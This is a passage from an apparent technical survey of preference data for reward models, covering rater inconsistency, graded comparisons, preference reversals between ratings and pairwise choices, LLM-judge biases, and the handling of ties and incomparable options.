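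Developers can rescale each person's ratings to have the same average and spread. This removes differences in how people use the scale, along with real differences in how much they care. The students who need the grant might lose some of the extra influence that ratings were meant to give them. Counting everyone's range equally is a judgement about fairness that developers can't confirm from the ratings.

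Another remedy is to describe each category clearly. If 4 means "perfectly helpful" to everyone, scores from different raters become easier to compare. But the scores then measure how well a response meets a shared standard, while the low-distortion voting rule discussed earlier requires scores that measure how much the response benefits the rater.

### Rating the same thing twice

All these methods assume that a rating reflects a preference the person already has. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that it often doesn't. Political scientists have found since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again. Other people have relevant values but work out an answer on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

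Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful prompts are. The researchers found pairs of similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

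Neither figure accurately measures how often people contradict themselves. An appendix gives a PRISM rate of 54.9% at the same similarity cut-off, based on 43,933 pairs. That larger set probably includes many different replies to the same prompt, which people can reasonably score differently. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical replies. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs came from prompts that the researchers expected to get different scores.

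The better evidence comes from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words. The two scores a person gave to a pair differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Three pairs are too few to give a general rate, though, because the rate of large differences was 24% for the reactor prompts and only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

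Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases can't show how often people repeat a score. They then sorted the cases by whether they thought someone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content.

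| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Mistake or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

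All 18 cases involving greetings and similar remarks ended up in the top row. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they used the type of content to assign the category. The greeting may also show a problem with the scale. Most people would prefer "Hi there!" to an insult, but it is unclear what would make a greeting worth 50 rather than 100. PRISM's scores come from conversations, so the rest of the exchange may have affected them.

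According to the paper, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts that the same person had scored. Someone who gives one prompt about self-harm 90 and another 20 can therefore count as inconsistent, even if only one of the prompts is dangerous and the rater would give the same scores again.

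The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. The verdict flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters instead of from all raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine these counts, since 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent half flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, so even 11% may overstate the effect of inconsistency.

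The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes aggregated judgements too permissive. However, removing either half would move the overall average by only about half that much. Strict raters may also look consistent because they give nearly everything in a serious theme a score close to 100.

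In reply to objections, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better statistical models of noise are not enough, because a rater with no preference needs different treatment from one whose preference depends on wording, and because errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. They also argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. They think that checking for inconsistency need not cost much. Repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

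They concede that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses reflect stable preferences, and they leave open how common the problem is elsewhere and whether filtering raters improves a reward model. Repeated items would also fail to catch a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "supportive", because that rater will give the same score twice.

### Slightly better, much better

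In a graded comparison, the rater says which response is better and by how much. As in any comparison, the rater's strictness cancels out, but the developer still has to decide how much "slightly better" should count.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each answer into a share of the population. "Slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, and "the same" means 50%. If z is the share for response A, the loss is

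loss = −z × ln P(A beats B) − (1 − z) × ln P(B beats A)

where both probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula. For a label of 75%, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's. The framework assumes that the labels for a pair average out to the true share of people who prefer A, whatever set of categories the raters see.

To make this more likely, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators what percentage each label stands for. In the earlier example, 95% of people preferred a reply without a spelling mistake. Someone who thinks the mistake is trivial would naturally answer "slightly better", but under these instructions they should choose the strongest label because nearly everyone would prefer the same reply. The label then measures expected agreement instead of how much better the reply is, so a small but obvious improvement again gets a large reward.

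Liu and colleagues tested the framework with labels simulated from an existing reward model. On RewardBench, a small Llama model scored 76.7% after training on two-level labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The simulated labels satisfied the framework's assumption, so the test shows that finer labels help if people use them as intended, but not whether people use them that way.

HelpSteer2-Preference compared ratings with preferences using real labels. Annotators rated two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then chose one of six answers from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or said that neither was valid. This let Wang and colleagues train both regression and Bradley-Terry models on judgements of the same responses, starting from Llama 3.1 70B.

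The Bradley-Terry loss can be adjusted for strength of preference in two ways, both of which count "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3. The margin version subtracts this number from the reward gap, so a response rated "much better" has to lead by 3 points to get the loss that the standard version gives when the two rewards are equal. The scaled version multiplies the loss by the number, as if the pair appeared in the data that many times.

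| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Extrapolating the change in the model's weights then raised the best score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as training uses the strength of preference. The result supports this for picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. RewardBench tests only such comparisons, so it doesn't measure whether ratings work as a scale across prompts. The annotators had also rated both responses just before comparing them, which probably made the two kinds of data more alike. And the researchers removed comparisons on which annotators disagreed widely or whose average rounded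 to zero, so the result is little evidence about divided opinions.

Using the numbers 1, 2 and 3 again assumes that the steps are equal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces these numbers with learned cut-points. It applies the ordinal model described above to the difference between two rewards instead of to a single reward. In the main version of the model, the cut-points for "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" are the same distance from zero.

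The researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks. The main version with learned cut-points had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and methods with fixed numbers won 4 of the other 5. On held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers added cut-points to models already trained with fixed numbers, the best came within one level 48.7% of the time. Learned cut-points therefore predict the strength of a preference considerably better, but their advantage in picking the better response is less reliable.

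Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels by one level to imitate raters with a miscalibrated sense of the scale. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they shifted every label, because the cut-points adjusted. Shared cut-points can correct for a habit that raters have in common, but not for one rater's "much better" being another's "slightly better", because the model has no information about who gave which label.

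## When two formats give different answers about the same responses

Developers often convert one kind of answer into another, as UltraFeedback did when it turned ratings into pairs. The conversion works only if an evaluator who rates A above B would also choose A over B.

Expecting two formats to agree about the same responses is a case of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference. In their 1988 paper *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compare measuring preferences to weighing objects. The same object should turn out heavier whether someone puts two objects on opposite sides of a balance or weighs each one separately.

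In a pairwise comparison, evaluators see two responses together and choose one, whereas in a Likert rating they see each response alone and give it a number. Psychologists have found that either difference can reverse people's preferences.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known experiment changed both how many options people saw at a time and how they answered. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

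| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer and riskier bets almost equally often, but they gave the riskier bet the higher price 88% of the time. Among them, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Careless answers would have produced reversals in both directions, but nearly all the reversals went the same way. The students had also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and the preferences that later reversed were as strong as the rest.

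Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to get rid of the effect. They tested 14 students individually, played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, and reminded each student of earlier answers before asking for a final one. Students still chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for the opposite reversal. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

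*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) reports an experiment in which most of these reversals happened because people set too high a price on the riskier bet. Circular preferences, such as preferring the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to $5, and $5 to the safer one, were not the main cause. Tversky's explanation for the high prices is that a feature gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, so a prize in dollars counts for more when people have to name a price in dollars. When the prizes were cinema passes or restaurant dinners instead, the number of reversals fell by nearly half.

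This mechanism may matter less for Likert ratings, since no quality of a chatbot's reply is itself measured on a 1-to-5 scale. But Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that ratings and buying prices also put gambles in different orders, so two formats can disagree even when people judge each option separately.

### The quality that matters most

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic showed people both options each time and changed only the kind of answer they asked for. In one problem, a government could choose between two road safety programs. The first would reduce yearly deaths from about 600 to 500 and cost $55 million. The second would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of the people asked to choose picked the first program, which would save more lives.

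Other people saw the same problem without the $55 million and filled in the cost that would make the two programs equally attractive, a task called matching. More than nine in ten named a figure below $55 million. Someone who answers $40 million implies that the first program is too expensive at $55 million and that the second is better. So most people favoured the first program when they chose and the second when they matched.

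This is the prominence effect, in which people give more weight to the most important quality when choosing than when matching. Choosing the option that is better on that quality is easy to do and easy to defend. Matching doesn't allow that shortcut, because people have to work out how much of one quality is worth how much of another.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the finding to other kinds of answer. Judgements of how strongly people preferred one option showed the same pattern as choices, judgements of an option's value in money showed the same pattern as matching, and ratings fell in between.

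If evaluators in the medical example care most about accuracy, comparisons should favour the accurate answer A over the warm answer C more strongly than ratings do. Reward models trained on the two formats could then trade accuracy against warmth at different rates, even though the same people judged the same answers. The size of this effect for chatbot answers is unknown. People in these experiments were told each quality directly, whereas an annotator has to work out how accurate an answer is.

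### Alone or side by side

Another kind of reversal depends largely on how easily people can judge a quality. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared joint evaluation, where people see the options together, with separate evaluation, where they see only one. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary.

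| | Entries | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionary | 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Second dictionary | 10,000 | Like new |

People who saw both dictionaries offered more for the first, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the second offered more. The question was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what people could see.

Hsee and colleagues attribute this to how hard each quality is to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Next to a dictionary with 20,000 entries, 10,000 looks small, so the number of entries starts to affect the price.

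An experiment with CD players tested this explanation directly. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Everyone learned that lower distortion meant better sound, but only some people learned that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| | Offer for 5 discs, better sound | Offer for 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
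| Seen together, range unknown | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone, range unknown | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, range known | $222 | $186 |
| Seen alone, range known | $222 | $177 |

One sentence about the range removed the reversal. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the players and the question stayed the same.

The same problem can flatten ratings. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on a score on an unfamiliar exam. With no information about the exam, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that these were the lowest and highest scores, the average rose from 3.0 to 8.3. A rating near the middle of the scale can therefore mean that the rater doesn't know how good something is.

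It is probably hard to judge whether a chatbot's reply is complete without seeing another reply. One about ibuprofen that doesn't mention blood pressure tablets may look fine until the evaluator reads one that does, whereas a spelling mistake or a rude tone is obvious without a comparison. If so, ratings of single replies give too little weight to what a reply leaves out. The problem should shrink as evaluators gain experience, because someone who has rated 50 medical replies knows what a good one usually contains.

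### People who rate and compare chatbot responses

The experiments on bets and dictionaries used options that researchers designed to produce reversals. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for disagreement between ratings and comparisons of ordinary responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers then checked whether the ratings of the two responses in a pair implied the same answer as the comparison.

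The two formats gave different answers for 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but its tables list that figure for an AI judge.) Most of these disagreements were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both picked a winner.

Even the 14.2% may not be due to the formats, because people often disagree when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, was almost the same, at 63.1%.

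Format could still have an effect. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated the responses marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract mentions an opposite case, in which density helped a response's ratings and accuracy decided the comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic could attribute their reversals to the format because nearly all of them went in one direction. To show the same for chatbot responses, researchers would need to have each person both rate and compare them, and do one of these tasks twice to measure ordinary inconsistency.

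Bansal and colleagues also tested how the difference affects training. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

| Trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
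|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons had a clear advantage when people compared responses. When people rated responses instead, the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points (last column), which is too small a lead to mean anything with 553 instructions. A developer who trains and tests in the same format could therefore overestimate how much a model has improved.

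### Two tests of AI judges with opposite results

GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers in the same study were similar to people's. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, but gave opposite winners in only 8.9%. Some of its ties came from the method, because the researchers asked for each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed.

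Later researchers asked which format makes AI judges more accurate, and got conflicting answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested how much style affects AI judges. Four open models judged pairs of existing chatbot responses. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or fix any errors. After the rewrite, the judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the responses and 9% when they scored them separately.

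A second experiment used responses that followed every formatting rule in the prompt, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges' only task was to check those rules, so every pair should have been a tie. The judges gave tied scores 85% to 93% of the time when they scored each response separately, but they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when they compared the two directly, even though they could answer that the two were equally good.

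*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reached nearly the opposite result with GPT-5 as the judge. The task was to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, with stored reference scores determining which was better. Landesberg measured how much of the available gain each format captured, where 0% means no better than picking at random and 100% means always picking the better response. The results for 7,000 pairs were as follows.

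| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when there was a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of available gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the difference comes from ties. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so most pairs tied, and ties were broken at random. When the scores tied but one response was better according to the reference, direct comparison nearly always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response that was easy to spot.

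The two papers disagree mainly because they tested different kinds of pairs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, the added difference was always irrelevant, so noticing it could only make a judgment worse. A judge that gave every response the same score would have passed both of that paper's experiments. In Landesberg's test, most pairs had a real difference, and a judge that missed it chose wrongly half the time. Comparing responses makes a judge more sensitive to relevant and irrelevant differences alike, so whether it helps or hurts depends on which kind the pairs contain.

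Low sensitivity doesn't fully explain the ratings' success. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* also tested responses that broke one, two or three formatting rules. When the researchers made these worse responses more assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the response broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of the ratings hardly changed. So when rating, the judges could detect a real fault while ignoring the tone. But a judge can count paragraphs without seeing another response, so formatting is well suited to separate evaluation, and the result might not hold for completeness.

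The harm from a mistaken verdict also depends on how the verdict is used. If two responses are equally good and the judge picks the more assertive one, the user who receives it is no worse off. In training, the same verdict raises the reward for assertiveness. After thousands of such verdicts, the reward model may score an assertive response higher even when it is wrong. Landesberg measured only selection and did not train any models, so the advantage of comparison in that study may not carry over to reward models.

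Pairwise comparison doesn't always have the advantage for selection either. When Landesberg had judges pick the best of four responses, they did worse by comparing all six pairs than by scoring each response separately.

| Judge | Prompts | Gain from separate scores | Gain from comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. In a larger test with GPT-5 on 3,741 prompts, comparisons again did better, capturing 51.3% of the gain against 20.7% for separate scores, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons. GPT-5's separate scores had captured 80% in the smaller test, and that difference between the two tests is bigger than any between the formats. Choosing a format for best-of-four selection on this evidence would be unwise.

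### Clear winners with almost equal scores

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, judge pairs of responses to 29 tasks. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. The rate was above 20% for 8 of the 29 tasks. For one reasoning task it reached 56%, so the most common verdict (the first response, the second or a tie) came up only 44% of the time. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

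Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can exaggerate differences that are weak or don't exist, which fits the unstable tasks. On those tasks, a developer who asks the judge once gets a winner, with no sign that the judge might pick the other response if asked again. Asking 50 times would show a nearly even split, which the Bradley-Terry formula would turn into a small reward gap.

A judge with no real preference would be very unlikely to give the same verdict all 50 times, but GPT-4o mini did so on 8 tasks and GPT-4.1 mini on 10. A consistent bias towards some irrelevant feature could produce the same result, though. The scores may also have hidden real differences, because both sets of responses averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better response to score higher.

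Noise also doesn't fully explain the small gaps. Repeated scores for the same response typically varied by about 0.6 points. With 50 scores per response, random variation alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1 points, and the observed gaps were two to four times that. The judges probably saw small differences between some responses, and the comparisons turned those differences into clear wins.

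Setting the judges to be as deterministic as possible reduced the share of differing verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. This makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The tests used few tasks and deliberately close response pairs, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary data.

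### Whether one format is right

Neither format seems to be more accurate in every case. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* recommends separate scores for tasks such as following instructions, on the grounds that comparison exaggerates small differences. Hsee's dictionary study suggests that comparison can work better, since people who saw only one dictionary ignored the number of entries, which is most of what makes a dictionary useful.

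The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable. In separate evaluation, people overlook important qualities that they can't judge without a comparison. In joint evaluation, they can give too much weight to whatever differs between the options, even if that difference would hardly affect them later. Manipulators can exploit either weakness.

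Hsee's examples illustrate both errors. In one experiment, one vendor put 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. People who judged the cups separately favoured the overflowing one, which held less ice cream, so joint evaluation was clearly better here. With the CD players, joint evaluation made people pay more for lower distortion, but an owner who listens to one player at home probably can't hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01%, and may get more value from room for 15 more discs.

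Sunstein concludes that the right evaluation method depends on its purpose. For chatbots, this suggests matching the format to how people will use the response. Most users see a single reply, so separate ratings may better reflect their experience of its tone or length. When a program generates several responses and keeps the best one, the judge's ability to tell them apart matters more. Landesberg makes a similar distinction between choosing a response and ranking whole models. A judge's scores can correlate fairly well with the reference scores across many prompts, because some prompts get better responses than others, even if the judge is poor at picking the best response to any one prompt. In Landesberg's main test, the correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

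However, matching the user's point of view doesn't work for qualities that evaluators need to know more than the user to judge. A patient who reads one reply about ibuprofen won't notice that it omits a warning about blood pressure tablets, and may rate it highly even though the omission can harm them. Sunstein would prefer what he calls global evaluation, in which people know everything relevant about the options, but accepts that it is often impractical. The CD experiment suggests an easier approach, which is to tell people what they need to know to judge one option properly. Developers could give raters a checklist of the warnings a good reply should contain, so they could spot an omission without seeing a second reply.

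A checklist can't settle every disagreement, because people sometimes form a preference only while they answer, as some of the repeated ratings in PRISM suggested. If an evaluator has never decided how much warmth matters in a medical reply, they may decide differently in a comparison than in a rating, and neither answer has to be a mistake. When developers pick one format here, they are also deciding how much weight warmth gets in the reward model.

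## Ties, refusals to choose and values that cannot be compared

A question with only two buttons assumes completeness, because an evaluator has no way to report that two responses can't be compared. The evaluator also can't report indifference, which completeness allows.

A "tie" button only partly solves this. An evaluator who compares the accurate answer A with the warm answer C could press it for at least four reasons:

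- **Indifference.** The answers are equally good, and the evaluator would happily swap either for the other.
- **Difficulty telling them apart.** One answer may be better, but the difference is too small to notice or takes medical knowledge to see.
- **No opinion.** The evaluator has never considered what makes a good answer of this kind, as with some of the greetings that people scored in PRISM.
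- **Incomparability.** The evaluator understands both answers and cares about accuracy and warmth, but finds neither answer better overall and doesn't think they are equally good.

A developer would want to treat these cases differently. For example, an expert could resolve the second but might be just as stuck on the last.

### The small-improvement argument

Two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. The usual argument for this relies on a slight improvement to one of them. Suppose an evaluator thinks that neither A nor C is better. Someone then corrects an obvious spelling mistake in A to produce A+. The evaluator prefers A+ to A, but still doesn't think A+ is better than C. If A and C had been equally good, anything better than A would also have been better than C, so they were not equally good.

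In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) credits this argument to Ronald de Sousa and notes that Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later used it. Her own example compares coffee with jasmine tea. Someone may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to dispute people's judgments about which drink tastes better to them.

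Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. A legal career starts out worse than a career in philosophy, and the lawyer's salary is raised until the legal career is better. If one dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, there must be a salary at which neither is better. If the careers were exactly equal at that salary, 50 cents less would make law worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so one dollar would turn a worse career into a better one, which contradicts the premise.

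Philosophers disagree about what relation is left. Chang describes three established positions and adds her own.

| Position | Defender | How A and C compare |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Donald Regan | One is better or they are equal, but we can't tell which |
| Incomparability | Joseph Raz | They don't compare at all |
| Vagueness | John Broome | It is neither true nor false that one is better |
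| Parity | Ruth Chang | They compare in a fourth way, "on a par" |

The salary argument, which resembles the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, gives some support to Broome's position. If "better" is vague as "heap" is, there should be a range of salaries where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to. Chang denies that the cases are borderline in this sense.

Chang argues for parity by comparing Mozart with Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too, even if neither is more creative and they aren't equal. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument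 may be a version of the heap puzzle.

For a developer, the positions differ mainly in what would help an evaluator who cannot choose. More information would help if the problem is ignorance, and a more precise definition of "better" in the guidelines might help if the problem is vagueness. Neither would settle a case of incomparability or parity.

### Choices as the only evidence

Economists in the revealed-preference tradition avoid the question by treating what a person chooses as what they prefer. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that this approach assumes completeness. Because every choice counts as a preference by definition, no choice can be evidence against completeness.

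Forced choices can still cause trouble for this view. Suppose an evaluator always picks A+ over A, but picks at random when comparing either of them with C. A quarter of the time, the evaluator will choose A over C and C over A+. Combined with the choice of A+ over A, these choices form a cycle, although the evaluator has no circular preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues more generally that forcing a choice between incomparable options can make a fully rational person look less than rational. This may explain some of the cycles that people don't repeat.

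Similarly, the Bradley-Terry model always gives two responses equal rewards when each gets half the votes, even though that split could come from indifferent people clicking at random, from people torn between accuracy and warmth, or from two groups with firm and opposite views.

The difference appears once someone improves one of the answers. Suppose A+ is the accurate answer, A, with a spelling mistake corrected. A+ beats A 95% of the time, but each splits the vote evenly with the warm answer, C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting rewards are 0.66 for A+, 0 for C and −0.66 for A. The model therefore predicts that A+ beats C 66% of the time and that C beats A equally often. In these predictions, correcting a spelling mistake appears to settle the conflict between accuracy and warmth, even though voters remain evenly split.

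This pattern doesn't prove incomparability, because evaluators who easily spot a spelling mistake when two answers are otherwise identical may overlook it when the answers have nothing in common. A fairer test would use improvements that people notice in any comparison and measure how large the improvement has to be before A+ starts to win.

### Utility without completeness

A set of reward functions can represent incomparability, but a single one can't. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework but dropped completeness, which he considered perhaps the most questionable of their axioms. In his theory, a utility function gives the preferred option a higher number, but it can also give different numbers to options that can't be compared, so a single function doesn't show which pairs are incomparable.

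In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved that a set of utility functions can fully represent preferences that leave some options unranked, provided the other standard axioms hold. A person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set agrees.

Suppose an evaluator is sure that a point of accuracy is worth between one and four points of warmth, but can't be more precise. Two functions, one for each end of that range, are enough to describe this evaluator.

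| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Accuracy + warmth | 4 × accuracy + warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 34 |
| A, slightly warmer | 8 | 3 | 11 | 35 |
| A, much warmer | 8 | 7 | 15 | 39 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 14 | 32 |

The functions rank A and C differently, so neither is better. The rankings still differ after the slight improvement, as in the small-improvement argument. But both functions rank the much warmer version above C, so a large enough improvement can end incomparability.

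### What training does with a tie

Early work on learning from human preferences separated two kinds of tie. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched two short clips of a simulated agent and could prefer one, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and excluded from the database any pair that people couldn't compare.

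Many later projects discard ties of every kind. For Llama 3, annotators could rate a response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than another. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's team merged the first two ratings for later training and discarded the comparisons given the other two.

Liu and colleagues use a loss for graded comparisons that counts a tie as half a win for each response, which pushes the two rewards together. They found that including a certain proportion of ties improved a reward model even when the total number of training pairs stayed the same.

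Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to predict ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare two versions. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper suggested in 1967 that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. With strengths s, this gives

P(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + ν s(B))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) s(A) s(B) / [(s(A) + ν s(B)) (s(B) + ν s(A))]

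where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. Roger Davidson's 1970 version instead preserves Luce's rule, so that the odds of A winning rather than B still equal the ratio of their strengths:

P(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + 2ν√(s(A) s(B)))

P(tie) = 2ν√(s(A) s(B)) / (s(A) + s(B) + 2ν√(s(A) s(B)))

Here ν can be as low as 0, a value that rules out ties. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that equally good responses tie half the time in both.

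The right way to handle ties depends on which model describes the evaluators. Suppose A and B have strengths of 7 and 3, so the true reward gap is 0.85. If a developer fits plain Bradley-Terry to many answers, the estimated gap is as follows.

| How evaluators produce ties | Ties dropped | Ties counted as half wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

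Dropping ties leaves the estimated gap between two options correct on average if Davidson's model is right, but exaggerates it if Rao and Kupper's is. Counting each tie as half a win for each option understates the gap under both models.

Chen and colleagues tested both models on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best version with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary Direct Preference Optimization, with the slightly higher-scoring version marked as the winner, made the results worse. Labelling them as ties and using either tie model avoided this decline. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, also uses a tie model, because plain Bradley-Terry often assigned sizeable reward differences to tied pairs.

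How ties are handled doesn't always matter. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens in simulated puzzles, compared dropping ties with counting them as half wins and found small, inconsistent differences.

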